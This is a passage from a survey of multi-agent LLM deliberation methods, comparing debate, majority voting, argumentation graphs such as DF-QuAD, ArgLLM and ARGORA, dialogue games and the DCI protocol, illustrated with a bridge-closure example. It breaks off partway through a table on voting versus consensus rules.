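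Choi and colleagues then tried two versions that need no answer key. In one, agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. Debate improved when agents gave more weight to the vote, which supports the view that the vote was the more useful part.

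### Giving both methods the same budget

A fairer test lets the vote use as many answers as the debate produces. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports such a test on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the debate, three agents each answered alone and then revised twice, which makes nine answers. For the vote, the same model answered nine times independently.

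Across four tasks in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The vote's lead was significant only on common-sense questions, where it was 2.3 points. Debate took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) because the agents had to reread one another's messages.

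In the transcripts, corrections outnumbered subversions in every condition, contrary to the counting model's prediction. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, and later rounds did not raise it further. However, using the same budget for more independent answers worked at least as well as discussion.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could affect other experiments. For models that write out long reasoning, the debate transcript sometimes grew longer than the model could take in, and no error was raised. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than the vote before they corrected this, and level with it afterwards. Poor results for long debates may therefore be due more to lost text than to discussion.

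Another way to isolate the effect of discussion is to let agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's, as RAND did with its control group in the early Delphi exercises. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared this isolated revision with debate, using copies of the same model. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.3% with debate and 41.0% with isolated revision, a difference that was not statistically significant. On difficult MMLU questions, isolated revision matched or beat debate for all three models tested. If agents can do as well by reconsidering alone, reading other agents' messages isn't worth the extra computation.

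Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, built a theory around this reading cost. They give each agent a fixed number of tokens, W, to cover everything it reads and writes. With n agents, a question of q tokens, messages of m tokens each and a small overhead c, the amount left for an agent's own reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

Suppose the bridge report takes 1,500 tokens, each message 500 and the overhead 100. With a 4,000-token limit, an agent working alone has 2,400 tokens left for reasoning, but a member of a five-agent debate has only 400. If comparing each girder in the table with the limit takes 600 tokens, the agent in the debate runs out of tokens before it can find the damaged one. With a 16,000-token limit, the two agents have 14,400 and 12,400 tokens left, and the difference hardly matters.

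Results from five open models on four reasoning tasks were consistent with this account. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest under tight token limits and almost disappeared under loose ones.

These results differ from those of Wunderlich and colleagues, who found a small lead for debate over self-consistency with similar amounts of computation. The disagreement is partly over how to make the comparison equal. Nguyen and colleagues count the text an agent reads against the space it has for reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues gave the methods equal computing budgets but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, gave each agent a separate context (the text a model can work with at once) instead of a shared one. Under a strict token limit, the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is the relevant one, and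 it favours voting. When models can read long texts with little computation, the comparison by Wunderlich and colleagues is closer to the real choice, and debate may have a slight advantage.

Debate and voting can also perform about equally well on average while differing on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average, because its many wins and losses largely cancelled out. A program that could tell in advance which questions would benefit from debate could beat either method. The study's program, which looked only at three independent answers, could identify questions on which debate would be safe but not those on which it would be useful.

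Most of these experiments used small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the strongest models score so highly on standard benchmarks that debate has little to improve. The evidence for voting is therefore weakest for the most capable models, especially on problems they still get wrong.

### When answers can't be counted

A majority vote needs answers that match. Five agents can vote on whether to close a bridge, but if each writes a two-page recommendation, no two will be identical. Choi and colleagues had this problem when they tested debate on news summaries, so they reported the best agent's score in each round instead of a vote. They found that discussion changed this score little on a sample of 30 articles.

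An alternative is to have a model read all the answers and choose one. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this method with three forms of deliberation on 270 questions. Five small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote a draft. In the baseline, GPT-4o, a stronger model, read the five drafts and chose the best. In the most elaborate form of deliberation, agents defended the drafts in a structured debate before GPT-4o picked a winner. The baseline had a win rate of 82.5% and the debate 13.8%, although the debate used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

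These percentages measure how often GPT-4o judged each method's answer to be better, not accuracy. GPT-4o had already chosen the baseline's answer from the five drafts, so it would probably prefer that answer again, whether or not it was correct. Kaushal and Singh had prepared a reference answer for every question, but they didn't report how often each method matched it.

The win rates are also hard to interpret. Kaushal and Singh say they compared each form of deliberation directly with the baseline, but the four reported rates add up to about 100%, as if all four methods had competed at once. In that case, equally good methods would win about 25% each, and 13.8% would be less bad than in a direct comparison. In the other two forms of deliberation, the weaker GPT-4o-mini ranked or scored the drafts, which gave the baseline a further advantage.

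Claude 3.5 Haiku, a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of the verdicts and on 78.1% of those the baseline had won. This agreement makes it less likely that the result was purely GPT-4o's taste, but two models can prefer the same wrong answer. The experiment provides almost no evidence about majority voting, since the baseline never counted votes. It mainly suggests that a capable reader may choose a draft it likes without a debate first.

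## The case for mapping contradictions as a graph of arguments

When agent 3 dismissed the 38% reading as a possible measurement error, no other agent had to answer the objection. The five agents voted, and the three-to-two result doesn't show which objections anyone had answered. Some researchers would instead write down every argument, mark which ones attack which, and use a fixed rule to decide which to accept. The decision would then depend on the attacks between arguments, and an agent couldn't strengthen a case just by agreeing with it.

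### Attack and defence

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Their content plays no part in the theory. Suppose the bridge also has a sensor that tracks a crack in one girder, and the agents produce three arguments:

- A: The sensor shows the crack growing, so the bridge should close.
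- B: The sensor was faulty, so its readings prove nothing.
- C: Engineers replaced the sensor before it took these readings.

Argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member, so {A, C} is conflict-free but {A, B} is not. A set defends an argument if its members attack all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. The set {A} is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks B, but {A, C} is.

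Dung offers a cautious and a permissive way to decide which arguments to accept. The cautious reasoner first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and continues until there is nothing to add. Here the reasoner accepts C and then A, so the result, called the grounded extension, is {A, C}. The permissive reasoner looks for preferred extensions, which are admissible sets not contained in any larger admissible set. The chain's only preferred extension is also {A, C}, so both methods accept A and reject B.

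The readings differ when two arguments attack each other. The inspection report contradicts itself in this way:

- D: The table shows one girder past the limit, so the reassuring summary is wrong.
- E: The summary calls all the main girders serviceable, so the figure in the table is a misprint.

Each argument is attacked by the other, so the cautious reasoner can accept neither. The grounded extension is empty and the contradiction remains unresolved. The permissive reasoner finds two preferred extensions, {D} and {E}, because each argument defends itself by attacking the other. Dung's own example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. For the city, the cautious result is a reason to send an inspector to measure the girder again. The permissive result identifies two coherent positions but doesn't help the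 city choose between them.

A third argument can break the deadlock. In a mock dispute that opens Dung's paper, a speaker from one of two warring countries blames the other government for blocking talks by refusing to recognise his own. His opponent replies that the refusal is mutual, so the two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify his side's refusal. Nobody answers this third argument, so both of his arguments enter the grounded extension.

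The example also shows a limit of the theory. The accusation is accepted because it is unanswered, whether or not it is true. Similarly, the cautious reasoner accepts that engineers replaced the sensor, even though no one has checked the maintenance log. The theory can be used to work out what follows from a list of attacks, but someone has to make sure that the list is complete and the arguments are sound.

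### Supports and strengths

In Dung's framework, arguments can only attack each other, and each one is either in a set or out of it. Later versions add support between arguments and give each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is before anyone considers the replies. A formula then adjusts each argument's score for the strength of the arguments that attack or support it. A common choice is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues published in 2016.

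DF-QuAD first combines an argument's attackers into one number and its supporters into another. For attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined attack is

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

and the combined support, s, comes from the supporters in the same way. Either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. An argument with base score b then has the final strength

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is at least as strong as attack, and

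b − b(a − s) if attack is stronger.

Support moves an argument's score part of the way from its base score towards 1, and attack moves it part of the way towards 0. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks and works inwards to the claim.

To apply this to the bridge, split argument A into the claim "the bridge should close", with a neutral base score of 0.5, and its evidence. "The sensor shows crack growth" supports the claim with a score of 0.8. "The sensor was faulty" attacks the claim with a score of 0.6, and "the sensor was replaced" attacks that objection with a score of 0.5. The objection weakens first:

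0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The claim then faces a support of 0.80 and an attack of 0.30:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.75

If the city's rule is to close the bridge whenever the claim's score reaches 0.5, the bridge closes. Without the sensor reading, only the weakened objection would remain, and the score would fall to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35.

That last figure is odd because it treats a suspected sensor fault as a reason to keep the bridge open, though a broken sensor is no evidence that the bridge is sound. The objection is attached to the claim, but it disputes the reading. If it were attached to the reading instead, it would lower the reading from 0.80 to 0.56 and leave the claim at 0.78. Removing the reading would then return the claim to 0.5, as it should. The formula can't detect a misplaced link, so whoever draws the graph has to put each attack in the right place.

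### Language models as authors of the graph

Building such graphs by hand is slow. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used a language model to build them. Their method, ArgLLM, takes a claim that is either true or false and prompts the model for one short argument in favour and one against. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which makes seven statements including the claim. In separate prompts, the same model rates its confidence in each argument from 0 to 100%. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and the claim counts as true if the result is above 0.5.

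Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on 500 claims from each of three sets, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. With GPT-4o mini, the best version of ArgLLM scored 81%, 75% and 71%. The same model, told to reason step by step before answering, scored 79%, 75% and 72%. They conclude that accuracy is comparable and that the real benefit is an explanation people can check.

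Accuracy depended heavily on the claim's base score. When GPT-4o set that score by first rating the medical claim, the smaller graph was 83% accurate. With a neutral score of 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell to 74%. The arguments alone were therefore less accurate than asking GPT-4o directly, which gave 85%.

ArgLLM uses one model, so it resembles a person listing pros and cons more than a group deliberating. *MArgE* (2025) extends it by combining evidence from several models. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building graphs from a discussion among several "experts", all language models. Each expert gives an answer, and the group then produces arguments for and against it. Another model, the orchestrator, runs the discussion and assigns the base scores. Every answer becomes the root of its own graph, and the answer with the highest final strength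 wins.

Discussions are repetitive, and repetition distorts the calculation. Suppose a second agent rewords "the sensor was faulty", also with a score of 0.6, and nobody attaches the reply about the replacement to the new version. The combined attack rises from 0.30 to 1 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.72, and the claim drops from 0.75 to 0.54, although no one has added information. ARGORA therefore filters out redundant arguments. It converts each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning and discards any new argument too similar to those one level up in the graph. It then compares the remaining candidates with one another to avoid attaching several versions of the same point to one argument.

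Once the graph is complete, ARGORA can look for decisive arguments by removing one link at a time and recalculating. In the bridge graph, this would give the following results.

| Link removed | Strength of "the bridge should close" | Effect of the link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | |
| Sensor reading supports claim | 0.35 | +0.40 |
| Sensor fault attacks claim | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Replacement attacks sensor fault | 0.60 | +0.15 |

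Only the sensor reading is decisive, since removing any other link would not change the decision. An engineer with only an hour should therefore check the reading first. A transcript of the same debate might show that agents mentioned the reading, but not whether the decision depended on it.

ARGORA also lets an outside judgment override the graph. The orchestrator reads a condensed transcript, without the graph or its scores, and rates its confidence in each answer. If its top answer differs from the graph's, the program searches for a single link whose removal would make the two match. It removes the link only if the orchestrator's confidence in its top answer exceeds the graph's confidence in its own by a set margin, and if the closer agreement outweighs the change in the other strengths.

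This is a strange way to correct a mistake, because the program removes a link to get the preferred answer without finding anything wrong with the argument. If the judge's preferred answer were to keep the bridge open, the program could reach it by removing the sensor reading. The judgment is also less external than it sounds, because it comes from the same model that scored the arguments.

### ARGORA's accuracy

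Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three experts on seven benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini throughout. Three of the benchmarks come from MuSR, a set of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. The table compares ARGORA's final accuracy with that of a single direct answer and of two majority votes, one of which used a step-by-step reasoning prompt like ARGORA's.

| Benchmark | One direct answer | Vote of three | Vote of three, ARGORA-style prompt | ARGORA |
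|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 79.6% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.2% | 75.8% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 39.4% | 39.9% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 61.2% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.3% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 53.6% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 56.4% |

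ARGORA beat both votes on five benchmarks, but on four of them it led the better vote by only about one to three points, on samples of 250 to 500 questions. Its lead was clearly larger on TruthfulQA, where a list of objections may be especially useful because the questions are designed to make a familiar falsehood seem right.

Jin and colleagues say the votes use as much computation as ARGORA, since each method uses three experts or three answers. But ARGORA needs many more model calls, because its experts also write supporting and attacking arguments and the orchestrator scores each one. Jin and colleagues also ran everything at temperature 0, which may have weakened self-consistency in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

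The graph does better in a narrower comparison. For each question the experts disagreed on, Jin and colleagues compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer that won after the calculation. On six of the seven benchmarks, all but object placement, the calculation corrected more answers than it made wrong. The override changed accuracy by about half a point or less on three benchmarks, lowering it on one of them, and had no effect on the other four.

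Jin and colleagues also gave ARGORA an invented report of a ransomware attack. They had planted inconsistencies in the report, such as a web address for the criminals' site that contained the victim's name. Three experts running on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, recognised the report as fabricated. A single copy of Qwen3-14B judged it real, as did the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The example illustrates well how objections can accumulate, but it is only one report, and the researchers chose its flaws.

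### Graphs built around the speakers

In a more recent test using debates between people, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, gave each speaker an agent that had read that speaker's statements. Each agent wrote one argument for or against a claim, such as "the petitioner wins". In the graph's next layer, each agent wrote one support and one attack, each aimed at any of the first arguments. Five speakers would produce a graph of sixteen statements, including the claim.

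The method also scores each link separately from the argument behind it. "The bridge is eighty years old" may be true and still be a weak reason to close the bridge, and a single score would not show the difference. The claim's base score comes from a separate "decision model", which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled the other steps. The 2,186 test cases came from six collections, including online arguments, formal debates, US Supreme Court cases and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles.

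| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek answering directly | 74.4% |
| Speaker graph, two layers, claim starting at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek reading the full graph and deciding | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of five DeepSeek answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model answering directly | 77.0% |
| Speaker graph, two layers, claim starting at the decision model's estimate | 78.4% |

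The large gap between ArgLLM and the speaker graphs suggests that it matters whose arguments go into the graph. ArgLLM prompts for one argument on each side of every statement, while the speaker graphs follow what the participants argued. But the full graph leads the decision model alone by only 1.4 points, or about 31 cases. Without the decision model's estimate, the graph was only 0.4 points more accurate than DeepSeek answering directly, and it did worse than the vote.

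The gain came from cases where the decision model was unsure. When it gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. A practical system might therefore build a graph only when the first estimate is close to 50%. In one such case, a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave the side in favour a 38.5% chance of winning over more of the audience. The graph raised this to 52.6%, and that side did win. Removing the influence of two rebuttals would have lowered the estimate to 49.2%.

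The most relevant test of the formal method compares its formula, DF-QuAD, with a model reading the same graph. DeepSeek received the arguments, links, scores and the decision model's estimate, but was still 3.3 points less accurate than DF-QuAD. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) gives one possible reason. When language models ranked arguments from the text of a debate, they only partly matched a related formula's ranking, and their results changed with the length of the debate and the order of the arguments. However, DF-QuAD always starts from the claim's base score and adjusts it, and the decision model's estimate was already better than DeepSeek's verdict. Part of the formula's advantage may therefore come from staying closer to a good starting point.

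These tasks also measure something narrower than decision quality. A model that correctly predicts which side won over an audience has recognised persuasive arguments, but those arguments may not be sound.

In the same study, Han and colleagues applied Dung's cautious reading to passages retrieved from the web. A model identifies pairs of passages that contradict each other and rates how credible each one is, and the more credible passage attacks the other. DeepSeek then receives all the passages, their ratings and a list of those in the grounded extension, and answers the question. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the hole to violent vomiting. The article was rated 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered no.

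This raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on questions chosen for their conflicting sources, with ten passages each. Giving DeepSeek only the list of accepted passages, without the ratings, lowered accuracy to 76.7%. On all three datasets, the method excluded nothing for most questions, because the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases. Some of these passages may still have contradicted each other, because Han and colleagues draw no attack between conflicting passages with equal ratings, so both can be accepted. By contrast, when there are only two arguments and they attack each other, Dung's cautious reasoner accepts neither.

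### Where the numbers and links come from

The calculation is exact, but its inputs are guesses by language models, often by the same model that wrote the arguments. If a model wrongly treats the sensor as faulty, it will tend to write that objection and then rate it highly, and DF-QuAD will carry the mistake into the claim's score.

The scores may also contain little information. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B to rate seven arguments in a debate about a carbon tax, and it gave each one either 0.8 or 0.9. If every argument scores about the same, the result depends mostly on how many arguments each side has and where they attach in the graph, so the method becomes a kind of vote again. Alfano and colleagues spread the scores out by also using how predictable each argument's wording was to the model.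 But predictable wording is not evidence of truth, and their ten test debates don't show that the new scores are more accurate.

Missing links are a more serious problem, because an attack that nobody records has no effect, and the graph doesn't show that it is missing. If the agents overlook the possible sensor fault, the claim's score rises from 0.75 to 0.90. If they record the fault but overlook the replacement, the score falls to 0.60.

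Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measured how well models recognise links between arguments in European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model tested, correctly labelled 74% of 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither. If its errors were independent, it would label all three links in the bridge graph correctly about 41% of the time. Human experts agreed with one another on 76.6% of the pairs, so some links may have no clearly correct label. ArgLLM partly avoids the labelling problem because it prompts the model for either an attack or a support, which sets the label in advance, though the model may still write an "attack" that doesn't counter its target.

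Cunningham and colleagues also compared graphs of full debates with graphs of summaries written by language models. One proposal, to continue a programme of better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the full debate, meaning opposition slightly outweighed support. In a summary by Claude Haiku, which left out much of the opposition, its strength was 0.89. ARGORA's outside judgment also relies on a condensed transcript, so the same kind of omission could affect it.

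Even with perfect links and scores, the choice of formula can decide the winner. A common alternative, quadratic energy, adds the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking arguments to get E. The claim then moves a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative. Suppose one argument for closing the bridge has a strength of 0.9 and two arguments against have 0.6 each. Under DF-QuAD, the combined attack is 0.84, so a claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.53 and the bridge closes. Under quadratic energy, E is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the claim ends at 0.46 and the bridge stays open.

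The formulas reflect different views about evidence. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) notes that under DF-QuAD, a single attacker with a score near 1 drives a claim's score almost to 0, whatever the claim's base score. This may suit safety decisions, where one serious defect should be enough to reject a claim, but it is risky when the scores are unreliable. In Jin and colleagues' tests, picking the best formula for each benchmark raised final accuracy by up to 2.8 points, which is larger than ARGORA's lead over voting in two of the five cases where it led. Picking the best formula required knowing the correct answers, so this method can't be used to decide a new question.

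Mutual attacks are also awkward because argument strengths may never settle when a graph contains a loop, as *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) points out. If D and E attack each other and both start at 1, repeatedly applying DF-QuAD sends both to 0, then back to 1, without end. Smoother versions of the formulas have solved every known case, but ArgLLM and ARGORA avoid loops by building trees. They therefore can't directly represent two arguments that attack each other, which Dung's theory handles easily.

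### Contesting the graph

Supporters can accept all these problems and reply that people can see and correct them. A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer, but in an argument graph the final number follows from the recorded scores and links. Anyone who disagrees with that number can find the entry responsible. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious attack a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 produced the right answer.

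They also prove that such corrections work in the expected direction. Under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never weaken the claim, and raising the score of an opposing argument can never strengthen it. In a free debate, a user can type an objection into the next prompt but has no such guarantee about how the agents will respond.

This is most useful when a value judgment is hidden in a number. Suppose someone adds the eleven-minute ambulance delay to the bridge graph as an attack on closing. If the delay is scored at 0.3, the claim for closing ends at 0.645 and the bridge closes, but at 0.9 the claim ends at 0.435 and the bridge stays open. Engineers cannot measure which score is right, but residents can see that the decision depends on the score and argue about what it should be.

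*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) uses shared graphs so that correcting an error in one case also helps with later ones. Its system, ArgEval, reads clinical guidelines and builds one general graph for each treatment of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on the patient's level of functioning, and the system keeps only the arguments that apply to the patient. When a doctor corrects an argument, the correction, right or wrong, applies to every later patient who meets the argument's condition. In tests, ArgEval was competitive with a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation per case, and a correction prompted by one case substantially improved its results.

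The reply depends on people finding the mistakes. Reviewers can spot a suspicious score more easily than a missing argument, and they may not read a graph with hundreds of entries. ARGORA's search for decisive links could show them where to look, but Jin and colleagues left testing whether such explanations help people to future work. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested ArgLLM with human users either.

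People can also contest a graph for bad reasons. Yin and colleagues developed an algorithm that adjusts the weights of the links until a claim reaches a desired strength. They intend it for cases where a result conflicts with users' preferences, and it worked well on artificial graphs. An official who had already decided to close the bridge could use it to find weights that justify closing it. But if the city kept every version of the graph, residents could see which weights the official had changed and ask why.

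## The case for fixed rules of discussion and closure

An argument graph shows which arguments attack which, but not who may add an argument, who has to answer it or when the discussion ends. Free debate also has few rules on these points, so agent 3 never had to defend its remark about a measurement error. Some researchers want fixed rules for what agents may say, what they must answer and how they reach a decision.

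### Dialogue games

In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken divides the formal study of argument into two branches. One concerns which conclusions follow from a given body of information, as in Dung's theory. The other models argument as a conversation that aims to resolve a conflict of opinion. Researchers in this second branch design dialogue games, which specify the moves each participant may make, the replies each move allows, and when the conversation ends. Scholars studied such systems in the Middle Ages, and the philosopher Charles Hamblin revived the subject in 1970.

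In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe base their account of dialogue on commitments, which are statements that a participant has made or accepted and that the others can hold them to. Krabbe (1999) argues that all speech binds the speaker to some extent, as a promise does. For example, suppose a host asks which vegetable a guest would like, and the guest says endive. If the host serves rutabaga because he doesn't care what the guest wants, he has gone against what his question committed him to. Similarly, people who make a claim in a serious discussion can't drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

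A simple game keeps a public record of each participant's commitments and might allow these moves:

| Move | Effect on the speaker's record | Permitted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim something | Adds the claim | Ask why, accept it or argue against it |
| Ask why | None | Give a reason or withdraw the claim |
| Give a reason | Adds the reason | Ask why, accept it or argue against it |
| Accept a statement | Adds the statement | None needed |
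| Withdraw a statement | Removes the statement | None needed |
| Point out a conflict in another's record | None | Withdraw one of the statements or explain how both can be true |

Suppose agent 3 claims that the bridge can stay open. Agent 4 asks why, and agent 3 answers that the inspectors measured the girders reliably and found them serviceable. Agent 4 points to the girder that has lost 38% of its steel. Agent 3 replies that this reading is an error, and that reply also goes on agent 3's record.

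Agent 3 is now on record as saying both that the measurements are reliable and that one of them is wrong, so agent 4 demands that it resolve the conflict. If agent 3 withdraws the reply about an error, it has no answer to the 38%. If it withdraws the statement that the measurements are reliable, it loses its reason for trusting the summary. It could keep both by showing that the inspectors used a faulty gauge on that one girder. Otherwise it has to give up its claim or find another reason for it, such as the ambulance delay.

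How easily participants can withdraw statements matters a great deal, and Walton and Krabbe studied this in detail. If agent 3 could withdraw anything without penalty, it could drop each statement under attack and bring it back later. But it must be able to withdraw some statements, or it could not correct its mistakes.

The game also has to suit the purpose of the conversation. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* distinguishes persuasion, which aims to resolve a difference of opinion, from negotiation, which aims to settle a conflict of interest with a deal. If the agents started trading a ban on lorries for a later closing date, "why?" would no longer be the natural response to an offer.

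Even a well-designed game only tests how well agents defend their positions, so Agent 3 might lose because it didn't know that a gauge was faulty. Someone also has to notice when two statements conflict, which is harder in ordinary prose than in the formal languages most dialogue games use.

### Rules about who may say what

In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) tested a few such rules on essay marking. Five agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B took turns. One proposed a score from 1 to 6, one cited evidence from the essay, one explained how the evidence supported the score, one could object, and a judge set the final score. With these roles alone, the final score matched the human experts' score on 20 of 72 essays (28%). When the final score was wrong, agents had tended to propose and challenge scores without tying them to the marking criteria.

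The researchers then required the explaining agent to name a criterion before judging whether the essay met it, and allowed only the proposing and objecting agents to suggest scores. Exact matches rose to 29 of 72, or 40%. The new rules corrected 17 scores but made 8 correct ones wrong, a net gain that is statistically significant only under a test that looks only for improvement. The researchers wrote these rules after studying debates about the same essays, and they didn't compare the system with a single agent.

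After the change, debates with wrong scores had almost the same pattern of argument as debates with right ones. Agents justified their positions in 225 turns, up from 52, and objected in 12, down from 57. An agent can cite the right criterion and still misjudge whether the essay meets it.

### Deliberative Collective Intelligence

Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), a protocol that Prakash published in March 2026, regulates the whole discussion. It has four roles. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer suggests options, the Challenger looks for hidden assumptions and risks, and the Integrator combines the group's ideas. Agents label every contribution as one of 14 moves, including "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence) and "update" (revise one's own position). The program rejects badly formed moves and prompts the agent again. As in a dialogue game, some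 moves call for particular replies, so a challenged agent should defend, refine or revise its position, or concede.

A session has five phases. The agents define the question, write down their first views alone, respond to one another, narrow the discussion to a few options and close the session. A shared document lists unresolved disagreements. Agents can add a new option before the last round if it is clearly different, plausibly better and backed by evidence.

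To decide, the agents score the remaining options against a list of criteria. The session can end if one option leads by a set margin, has enough support or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise, the agents challenge the options again, for at most two rounds by default. The program then forces a decision through a series of tie-breakers. The first picks the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons, and the last lets the Integrator choose between the top two.

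Every session produces a closing record. For the bridge, the record might include the decision to close it and list the ambulance delay as an unresolved objection. A minority report would explain why agent 3 still doubts the 38% reading. The next action would be to measure the girder again, and the city would reopen the question if the new figure was below 30%.

Prakash compared DCI with four other methods on 45 tasks. Every agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning turned off. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored the results from 1 to 10, blind to which method had produced them.

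| Method | All 45 tasks | Hidden-profile tasks (5) | Routine tasks (5) | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four answers, model picks the best | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI beat free debate by 0.95 points, a statistically significant difference. More than half of this advantage came from ten software design tasks, on which free debate scored only 5.78. On the other 30, DCI led by about half a point. Free debate scored slightly higher on the five tasks built around real disagreement, where a protocol that preserves dissent should be especially useful.

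DCI did best on hidden-profile tasks, the only category in which it beat a single agent. It scored 9.56, the highest of any method, but there were only five such tasks, and every method scored above 9. The single agent also received the full problem, so it didn't have to get missing information from other agents.

On routine tasks, DCI did much worse than every other method, partly because its agents invented disagreements about straightforward questions. Across all 45 tasks, it scored significantly below a single agent while using about 62 times as many tokens.

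Prakash also removed parts of the protocol one at a time and tested each reduced version on 25 tasks. The average score was 8.61 without the roles, 8.32 without the labelled moves and 8.33 without the closing procedure. None of these differed significantly from the full protocol's 8.24, so the experiment gives no evidence that any one of these parts improves the answers.

The closing record is a better argument for DCI. Every DCI session produced one, and 98% included a minority report, which no other method provided. But a user could ask a single agent to list objections and conditions for reopening a decision. The single agent already named more objections than DCI and more risks (10.5 per task compared with 4.3). It can't provide a record of which participants disagreed and why, although such a record is less useful when all the participants are copies of one model.

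### Votes and agreement

Most designs use a simpler rule to close discussion. Motger and colleagues found 97 designs with a formal decision rule. Of these, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required unanimous agreement, usually with a limit on the number of rounds.

The choice of rule can change the outcome even if no agent changes its mind. Suppose the bridge agents can also vote to ban lorries. Two agents prefer closing the bridge, then the ban, then keeping the bridge open. Two have the opposite order. The fifth prefers the ban, then closing, then keeping it open. In a plain vote, closing the bridge and keeping it open tie at two votes each, so no option has the support that a majority or unanimity rule requires. A ranked vote can add up each option's positions in the five rankings and choose the lowest total. Closing gets 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10, keeping the bridge open gets 11, and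 the ban wins with 9, although only one agent ranked it first.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three consensus rules in debates among three copies of Llama 3. With the 8B model, voting led by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning benchmarks, while consensus led by 2.8 points on three knowledge benchmarks. The paper recommends choosing the rule to suit the task, but its results with the 70B model make this advice less convincing.

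| Benchmark | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus | 70B, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
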